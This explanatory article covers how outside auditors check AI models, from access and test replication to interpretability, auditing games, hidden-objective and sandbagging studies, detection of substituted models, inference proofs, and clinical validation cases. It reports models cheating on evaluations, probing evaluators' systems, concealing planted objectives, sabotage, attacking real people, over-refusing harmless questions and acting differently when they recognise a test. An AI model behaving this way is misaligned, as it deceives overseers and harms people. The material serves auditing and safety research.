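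Developers object to deeper access mainly because leaks could give away trade secrets and let strangers run a model without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues answer that the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and run the auditor's procedures there. It could also give the auditor a mock model for developing tests, then run the finished tests on the real one. These arrangements don't remove all the risk, because a recipient might reconstruct the weights from some internal readings. As of 2024, nobody had designed an interface that was flexible, thorough and secure. Auditors can instead work on the developer's premises under confidentiality contracts, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues add that developers already run a similar risk with their own staff, whom competitors regularly recruit.

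The expense and time involved are harder to address. Site visits are expensive, and unless the developer shares its fine-tuning code and settings, an auditor who wants to fine-tune a model can need weeks or months to get their own right.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for queries because they produce evidence about the particular system under audit, work whatever is inside it, and show how it would behave in practice, with less risk of a leak. The paper calls black-box access the necessary minimum and leaves open when auditors need more. Casper and colleagues could accept that. The access auditors get should depend on the claim they are checking. An auditor can use conversations alone to check how often the retailer's chatbot misstates the refund terms, but a developer that says its model cannot help anyone build a weapon should have to let auditors examine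 the model's internals. Brundage and colleagues also want access to be proportional to the audit's scope and level of assurance. They suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share even with auditors.

### Re-running the developer's tests

Reviewing the developer's own evidence is usually the least expensive way to start checking a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes confirming a developer's assessment from testing the model by different methods. The Forum is an association of frontier developers, so it describes outside assessment from the perspective of the companies being assessed.

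The most direct way to confirm a developer's results is replication, which means running the developer's tests again. Since a full repeat is expensive, assessors concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They need the exact prompts and scoring rules, and a model version nearly identical to the one the developer tested, which is often hard to get. According to the Forum, replication often reveals mistakes in the original test code, biased scoring, or results that change with minor rewording or with the setting that controls how random the model's answers are.

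Repeating a test seldom gives the same number, because the model's answers vary. In an invented example, a developer reports that its model completes 18% of a set of dangerous tasks, just under a limit of 20%. An auditor runs 200 such tasks and gets 22%. The auditor's 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 28%, so the result does not contradict the developer's figure, but it does not support the claim that the model is below the limit either. The auditor should run more tasks or say that the question is open.

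Even an exact match would only show that the developer ran its test correctly, and the test may measure the wrong thing. A quiz about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, and a hacking exercise may reward skill at puzzles. The Forum therefore describes separate reviews of the test design and of the reasoning that leads from the scores to a safety claim. A design review can't catch coding errors, which appear only when someone runs the test, so an auditor who relies on the developer's results has reason to review the design and rerun the test.

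### Writing independent tests

A developer knows its own model when it chooses the tests, and over time it may train the model to pass them, even without meaning to. An auditor who writes new tests avoids both this problem and contamination, and can also try attacks the developer did not think of.

Agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, may reach a test's goal by cheating, in which case a high score does not measure the skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, built a monitor to detect cheating in its own evaluations. It treats the measured rates of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. In one hacking test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. An auditor who looked only at the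 score would have recorded an ordinary failure. Auditors therefore need to read at least a sample of the transcripts, including those of runs that look uninteresting.

### Varying the inputs

A model that does a task correctly once may still fail the next time, or when a user words the request differently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this reliability with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

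The usual score is the share of single tries that are correct. The consistency score is much stricter: it is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. If a model was right on c of its six tries at a question, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The family's score is the product of the results for its four questions. A model that slips once in six tries scores 83% on that question by the usual measure, but only 5/15, or 33%, for consistency. Its score for the whole family is then also 33%, even if it never missed the other three questions.

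The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% on consistency. The gap was wider for lower-ranked models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91% on single tries and 63% on consistency, partly because it refused some harmless questions.

Comparing the two scores also shows what kind of errors a model makes. GPT-6.2 Astra, the leader, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been random, it would have gotten 16 tries in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶), but its consistency score was 92.4%. Most of its errors must therefore have come from questions that it got wrong every time. Across all the models, these repeatable failures and occasional ones each accounted for about half of the lost points. An auditor should report the two kinds separately, because a deployer can learn to avoid repeatable failures, while a single round of tests may miss an occasional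 one.

Variants matter because a failure on one question did little to predict failures on the others in its family. Each of the 12 best models failed just one question in most of the families where it failed any. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although a manual check had found nothing ambiguous in it. An auditor who used only the original wording would have missed most of those failures.

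These figures are not the error rates a user should expect, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong and set a demanding standard of 16 correct answers in a row. People who tried the original questions got 91% of them right. The results also depend on the model's settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35% for consistency when set to reason briefly before answering and 68% at its highest setting. Longer reasoning costs more, so a deployer may well choose a cheaper setting than the one audited, and the auditor should test the setting that customers will get.

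### Checking stated confidence

Users can live with some errors if the model warns them when it is unsure. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the answers to which it gives 90% confidence. To check this, the auditor groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group with its actual accuracy. A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the size of the groups:

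ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total.

Suppose a model that sorts insurance claims gives 600 answers with 95% confidence, 300 with 80% and 100 with 60%, and that 540, 240 and 45 of them are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5, 0 and 15 percentage points. The calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by group size, is only 4.5 points. But if the insurer pays claims without human review whenever the model's confidence is 95%, only the top group matters, and its 60 errors are twice as many as that confidence implies. Even a perfectly calibrated model is no help in deciding which answers to check if it gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy.

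Many chatbots don't state their confidence as a number, so auditors must judge their wording. Kelly and colleagues used another model to label whether the wrong answers in their study expressed doubt or offered an alternative. Anthropic's models did so in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second labelling model found a smaller gap in the same direction. Because the researchers did not label the correct answers, these results don't establish that Anthropic's models are better at detecting their own errors. Those models may hedge more often whatever the question, so an auditor has to examine both correct and wrong answers.

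### Inspecting the internals

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. Interpretability tools help an auditor relate the activations to things people understand. A probe is a small classifier that detects one property, such as the user's politics in Casper and colleagues' example. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept, and the auditor checks which are active. With steering, the auditor adds a chosen pattern to the activations, such as one associated with honest answers, and observes whether the model's replies change.

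These tools produce leads that the auditor has to follow up. If features related to government regulation are active, the model may have a bias on the subject or may just be discussing it, and the auditor can only tell which by asking further questions. How useful the tools are therefore depends on how well the person or program using them investigates. Researchers have begun to measure this skill by planting faults in models.

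### Experiments that test the auditors

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, and teams who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means scoring well in training in ways the developers did not intend, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026). Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. This supports Casper and colleagues, but because only one team failed, it is unclear whether the weights, the data or the teams' skill made the difference.

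*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which auditors tried to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. Black-box access was not enough for the auditors to do so. Several internal methods looked promising, but the researchers tried these only after they knew which models were sandbagging, and they warn that the results are not strong evidence that the methods would have worked in the game. With ten models and one team of auditors, the researchers could not calculate a detection rate.

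Human teams are scarce and can play each game only once, because they then know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, instead used an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, the agent solved Marks and colleagues' game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

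One planted objective cannot show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for their benchmark, AuditBench. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Half of the models learned the behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. This criterion is generous, because a real auditor would have to decide which of the ten to report.

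With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many different openings, which the model under audit continued as plain text instead of replying in a conversation. The audited model's training not to confess had less effect in this format. No white-box tool did as well. Steering the models towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%, because they often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

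These results contradict Casper and colleagues less than they first appear to. The best "black-box" tools need control over the raw text that the model receives, which a public chat window does not offer, so an auditor would still have to negotiate for more access than a customer has. Some white-box tools also helped on some models. On the easiest group to audit, models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In one such model, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with either of two black-box tools.

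The hardest group of models had learned from conversations and had the stricter training. The agent's average success rate on this group was 22.2%, and it did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute much of this to how the agent used its tools. It never used the simple version of text completion in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available. In another case, a sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming contests, a clear clue that the model cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. A more capable agent might have followed up on the clue. On the other hand, the planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident, because narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces inside a model.

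Detection is easier when a model has not learned to hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit methods on three models trained to sabotage the company and two benign ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and raised no false alarms. They rightly conclude only that the company's audit would detect current Claude models if they were overtly trying to sabotage it. The result does not show whether the audit would catch a model that concealed its sabotage.

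### When the model recognises a test

All behavioural tests rely on the assumption that a model will act in use as it did in the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, undermines this assumption. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also gives this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

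A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, or changed its behaviour. Even so, when a model often considers this, an auditor can infer less from its good conduct. Suppose 1,000 test runs show no misconduct. Taken at face value, they give 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%. But if the model considered whether it was being tested in 960 of them, only 40 runs show how it acts without that thought, and 40 clean runs can only rule out rates above about 7%. The appropriate upper limit lies between these two figures, depending on how much the suspicion affects the model's choices.

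Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. Anthropic used interpretability tools on transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2 and found signs in 43% of them that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how the choices changed, or even whether they changed for the better. The objection is fair, because readers cannot correct a safety result for bias without knowing the bias's direction.

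peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a simple experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released together with Mythos 5.2. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, it cheated in 34% of runs. After peralice added one line to say that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and its author calls the findings very tentative.

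*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compares how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose moved the results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved them in the other. This may explain why peralice's single line about the benchmark measuring behaviour had such an effect, since it hinted at the purpose. The findings also mean that an auditor can't assume that models always do better in tests than in real use.

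Auditors can run each scenario in two versions, one with a cue that it is a test and one without, and report the difference next to the score. Developers can compare test results with decisions from real use, as OpenAI has begun to do, but an outside auditor needs access to usage records to do the same. With white-box access, an auditor can try to use steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Hua, Qin and colleagues explored this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). The false confessions in AuditBench are a reason for caution, because a steered model may show behaviour that the unaltered one would never produce.

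Auditors can also treat a model's misconduct as important evidence even when its reasoning describes the setting as a simulation, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In July 2026, during a hacking test at UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulation, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, for reasons that did not hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

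No comparable rule exists for good behaviour. Auditors often detect awareness of a test by reading a model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. More realistic tests may postpone the problem, but a more capable model may also notice subtler clues. After the July incident, Anthropic and UK AISI agreed that Mythos 5 had been the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. More tests of the same kind would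 not resolve this disagreement, because both explanations predict good behaviour.

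## Checking that the audited model is the one in use

An audit is of little use to customers if their answers come from a different model. The developer may have updated the model since the audit, or the company that hosts it may have replaced it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe the usual forms of model substitution. A provider may run a smaller model, one from a different family, a version with further training, or a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits and so needs less memory. The provider may do this to save money or because the advertised model is overloaded.

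The system around a model can also change while the model stays the same. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists such changes as cheaper hidden instructions, a shortened memory of the conversation, less reasoning before each answer, and reuse of stored answers to similar earlier questions. Customers would seldom notice any of these from the text they receive.

### Version records and fingerprints

The easiest check is to compare the version in the audit report with the provider's deployment log, which should list which version was running and when. A matching version name is weak evidence, because a developer can change a model without renaming it. The auditor therefore computes a hash of the weights file, as for a dataset, and should also hash the hidden instructions, filters and settings.

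The provider's servers then recompute the hashes whenever they load the system, and the auditor compares them with those in the report. Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring to detect this kind of configuration drift. This check works well against honest mistakes, such as a server that missed an update. But the auditor has to trust the software that computes and logs the hashes, and a dishonest provider could log the right hashes while running a different system. A mismatch can also be innocent, because converting the file to another format changes the hash just as replacing the model does.

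### Comparing outputs

An auditor who doesn't trust the provider's records can send questions to the live service and compare its answers with reference answers from the approved model. To be sure the reference answers are genuine, the auditor needs either the approved model's weights or a supervised session with it.

Asking the model what it is hardly helps. Cai and colleagues found that models named at most their family and developer, and gave reliable answers about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. Hidden instructions often made them claim another identity. The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish the writing of four models from that of their quantised copies. Accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing, although earlier researchers had reached about 98% using the same kind of classifier to tell unrelated models apart.

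Another method compares two collections of answers, word by word, and tests whether they could have come from the same model. With smaller models, in most cases the test detected a quantised copy (one stored at lower numerical precision) only about 5% of the time. This was about the same as its allowed false-alarm rate, so it did little better than chance. Cai and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to each word give stronger evidence, but many providers do not disclose them.

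Honest providers complicate the comparison because they choose different settings for the same model. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that allows for this. The auditor runs the claimed model over each reply from the service and measures how surprising the model finds each token, meaning a word or part of a word. The score for a reply is

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²),

where s_t is the surprise at token t, H_t is the surprise the model would expect there, and σ_t² is the variance. The auditor first adjusts the assumed randomness setting so that the scores in the whole batch centre on zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. Then the auditor counts the replies that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal curve, 200 honest replies would contain about 0.3 of these on average. If the provider had answered a tenth of the requests with another model, 20 of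 the replies would be foreign, and some of them would probably stand out. The auditor sets the alarm threshold by simulating honest providers with many different settings.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes of computing. Across 26 honest services, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, while two older tests with the same allowance for honest variation detected nothing. In one of the other three settings, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, and the test missed it every time. The test also counts moderately compressed copies as honest, so an auditor who wants to detect such compression needs another method.

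### When the provider recognises the auditor

All these comparisons fail if the provider can tell which queries come from an auditor. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could match incoming questions against known benchmarks, then send the matches to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. This works even if the model cannot detect tests, because the sorting happens before it receives the question.

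A standard result in statistics limits how far a provider can get with this. Suppose it answers a share ρ_users of ordinary queries with the substitute and a share ρ_audit of the auditor's. Then

ρ_audit ≥ ρ_users − δ,

where δ is the total variation distance between the two kinds of query. This is the largest possible gap between them in the probability of anything the provider can observe. If δ is zero, the provider has to treat both alike. If it is 0.1 and the provider cheats on 30% of ordinary queries, at least 20% of the auditor's queries also go to the substitute. An auditor who could recognise every substituted reply would then have less than a 1 in 70,000 chance of missing the fraud in 50 independent queries. But if δ is close to 1, because the auditor sends famous test questions from a registered account, the provider can treat every audit query honestly and more queries will not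 help.

The auditor should send realistic questions from ordinary accounts at ordinary times, so that the provider is less likely to recognize the test. Even then, 200 unremarkable questions from one new account can look suspicious together. It is safer to check replies that real users have already received, with their permission, because the provider sent those replies before anyone chose them for checking.

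*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the server makes a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity as it produces a reply. A verifier can later run the model on the same text and compare fingerprints. In the paper's tests, the method detected changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision with no false positives or false negatives. If the provider has to supply a fingerprint with every reply, it must do so before it knows which replies the auditor will check. The verifier needs the model's weights and the full conversation, including any hidden instructions, so an auditor with deep access can use the method, but a customer of a closed model can't.

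### Hardware that reports what it runs

Some chips have a protected mode, called a trusted execution environment, that is designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering a running program. The chip hashes the program it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor checks the signature on this report, called an attestation, and compares the hash with that of a program it has already inspected.

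The attestation covers the weights only if the program hashes the weights file and refuses to run any other. The program also has to sign each reply with a key that never leaves the protected mode. Otherwise, the provider could show the auditor one server and send customers to another. Anthropic has worked with Pattern Labs on a related design, Confidential Inference, which is mainly meant to protect users' data and the model's weights. In this design, only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can read the data.

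Attestation slows a model down far less than a cryptographic proof does, but the auditor has to trust the chip maker. According to Song, this means trusting its master keys, its built-in software and the chip's resistance to leaks through side effects such as timing. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Nvidia's declared protection for its widely used H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This exclusion matters more in an audit than in most uses of attestation, because the party under suspicion may have the chip in its own building.

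### A commitment and a proof

With a cryptographic proof, the auditor does not need to trust the provider or the chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment, a short string that binds it to one set of weights without revealing them. The provider then supplies a proof with each reply, and anyone with the commitment, question, reply and proof can check that the committed weights produced the reply.

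A toy model with two secret weights, 9 and 14, shows how this is possible. Given a number x, it returns 9x + 14. Its weights and answers are whole numbers below 100. To commit to the weights, the provider raises 2 to the power of each one, divides by 101 and publishes the remainders, which are 7 for 2⁹ and 22 for 2¹⁴.

A customer sends the number 3 and gets the answer 41. The customer doesn't know the weights but can calculate 7³ × 22 = 7,546, which leaves a remainder of 72 when divided by 101. Dividing 2⁴¹ by 101 also leaves 72. The remainders match because 7 and 22 are the remainders of 2⁹ and 2¹⁴, and (2⁹)³ × 2¹⁴ = 2⁹˙³⁺¹⁴ = 2⁴¹. If the provider had used a cheaper model with weights 9 and 10, the answer would have been 37. The customer would have detected the switch because 2³⁷ leaves a remainder of 55.

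The toy example is not secure. Anyone could try all the possible weights until one gave 7, or use two answers to work out both weights with school algebra. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody could try them all. A language model also multiplies hidden numbers together, rounds them and compares them, which this trick can't handle. The provider therefore has to send a proof, which is additional data that lets the verifier treat the whole calculation as a set of equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials agree at only a few points, so a check at a random point almost always exposes a false calculation. In a zero-knowledge proof, the provider also mixes in random numbers so that the proof reveals nothing about the weights.

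### Speed and cost

Such proofs were impractical for large models until recently. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the best of them as thousands of times slower than running the model normally. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster prototype, FlashProve. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and they tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model from Meta. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

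*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to compute and then covers roughly 16 million requests. FlashProve runs faster when it handles many requests at once. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives a speed of 111 tokens a second for batches of 24 requests and 17 for a single request. A full batch takes nearly four minutes, so customers would get proofs some time after the model's replies.

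Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes another system from the same month, which handles longer texts but does not hide the weights.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed on one chip | About 110 tokens a second, in batches | About 44 tokens a second, for a text of 4,096 tokens |
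| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Computing time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The figures for computing time are not directly comparable, because each team measured against a different way of running the model. Solberg estimates that proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. An auditor could have 1,000 randomly chosen requests proved for $64, but a provider would be unlikely to have every conversation proved. Solberg calculates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 of Sable's proofs, so for now the system suits openly available models. FlashProve is not in commercial use either, and Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей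 штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

### What the proof covers

Both systems prove the output of a modified model. Chips round results slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they handle together, but a proof requires exact arithmetic, so the researchers convert the model to use only whole numbers. In Solberg's test on encyclopaedia text, the converted Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from its original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. The effect on ability may be small, since two newer models that Solberg converted scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Even so, the proofs describe what customers get only if the provider serves the converted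 model, and the auditor should test that version.

The proof may also cover less than the whole reply. By default, FlashProve checks a single token, and it does not check the random choices a model makes between likely words. If a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes because it is valid for the shorter reply. Sable covers every token and the rule for when to stop. Solberg, who makes these comparisons, built Sable, but the comparisons concern published features that anyone can check.

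Song wants to leave the provider's normal software unchanged. The provider records its calculation and commits to the record, and only then does a random procedure select parts of it for proof. If a fraction σ of the work is faulty, k samples detect this with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^k.

If half the work is faulty, the probability that 105 samples all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, a provider would have less than one chance in a trillion of success. To get the same protection when only a tenth of the work is faulty, the auditor needs 691 samples. With the default threshold of one half, the provider could do slightly less than half of the work wrongly on every reply and stay within the rules. Song's complete proof for a small, 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds of chip time, so the method is well behind FlashProve in scale.

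Errors in the software are another risk. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound. Pogorelec reports that they do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare the three by hand.

### What proofs leave open

A commitment binds the provider to a model, but that model may not be the one the auditor examined. To confirm that it is, the auditor has to either compute the commitment from the audited weights, or demand proofs for its own test questions and check that customers' proofs refer to the same commitment. This would prevent one form of deception, though Brundage and colleagues' highest assurance level requires auditors to rule out every material form.

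The proof also doesn't show how the model was made, since proving what a developer trained it on is a separate problem. It doesn't cover everything that reaches the user either. If a chatbot looks up a price in an outdated database, a proof can confirm that the audited model processed that price, but not that the price is correct. Song explicitly excludes the truth of such outside information.

A proof shows which model produced a result, but not whether that model is acceptable. If a hiring tool ranks women's applications lower, its provider can still supply a valid proof for each of those rankings.

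## Checking the results in real use

A model can pass every test before release, run unaltered on the provider's servers and still perform badly. An auditor can only detect this by checking what happens to the people whose cases the model handles.

The people an AI system is used on may differ from those in the test data. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) attributes most failures of predictive accuracy in healthcare AI to such differences. The developer may also have trained and tested the model on predicting the wrong thing. Staff may ignore an alarm because they have seen too many false ones, or follow bad advice because the system is usually right. Conditions also change after release. For example, a credit model built on years of low unemployment may misjudge borrowers in a recession.

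Medicine has some of the best-documented cases, because hospitals record what later happens to their patients.

### Outside validation: the Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), hundreds of US hospitals deployed it before anyone had evaluated it independently.

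Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a check on 38,455 stays at the university's own hospitals. They excluded scores that came after a clinician had already intervened, and the area under the curve fell to 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the results were as follows:

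| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Its overall accuracy was 80%, while a model that never raised an alert would have scored 93%. Its alerts also gave staff little new information. Only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis cases were ones in which the model flagged a patient who had not received antibiotics in time.

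The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap between the two sets of figures. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition of sepsis. An auditor who accepted that definition and re-ran Epic's tests might well have confirmed its figures.

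The first version also used antibiotics as an input, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). A doctor who prescribes antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so this resembles the leakage in the study that predicted high blood pressure from blood pressure drugs.

Results from one hospital system don't show how a model performs everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside validations of the first version of the Epic sepsis model have produced figures from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends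 on hospital factors*. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that clinicians cannot judge how a model performs across a population because they see alerts one patient at a time. The doctors who used the Epic model could therefore hardly have noticed how well or badly it performed at their hospitals.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues, who include some of the researchers from the 2021 study, tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems. Its area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so most alerts were still false.

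The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The figures also leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic considers such early scores unreliable. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of the model.

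### Predicting the wrong thing

Improving a model's accuracy does not help if it is predicting the wrong thing. Many US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

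At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The algorithm, which did not use race as an input, predicted each patient's health care costs for the following year as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. But Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, lower trust in the health system and doctors' own biases contribute to this gap.

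A common test of such a score asks whether it means the same thing for both groups. For an outcome Y and a risk score R, the condition is

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

where E is the average. If Y is cost, the algorithm roughly passes. In the top 5% of scores, the average cost was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. If Y is the number of chronic conditions, it fails. An auditor who took the developer's target for granted would have found no bias. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) likewise concludes that a conventional check of validity would have cleared the model.

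To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors made the final decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Their share would have been 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had chosen those with the worst predicted health in each score band. An auditor should therefore not assume that human reviewers will catch an algorithm's mistakes, but can measure how many they catch.

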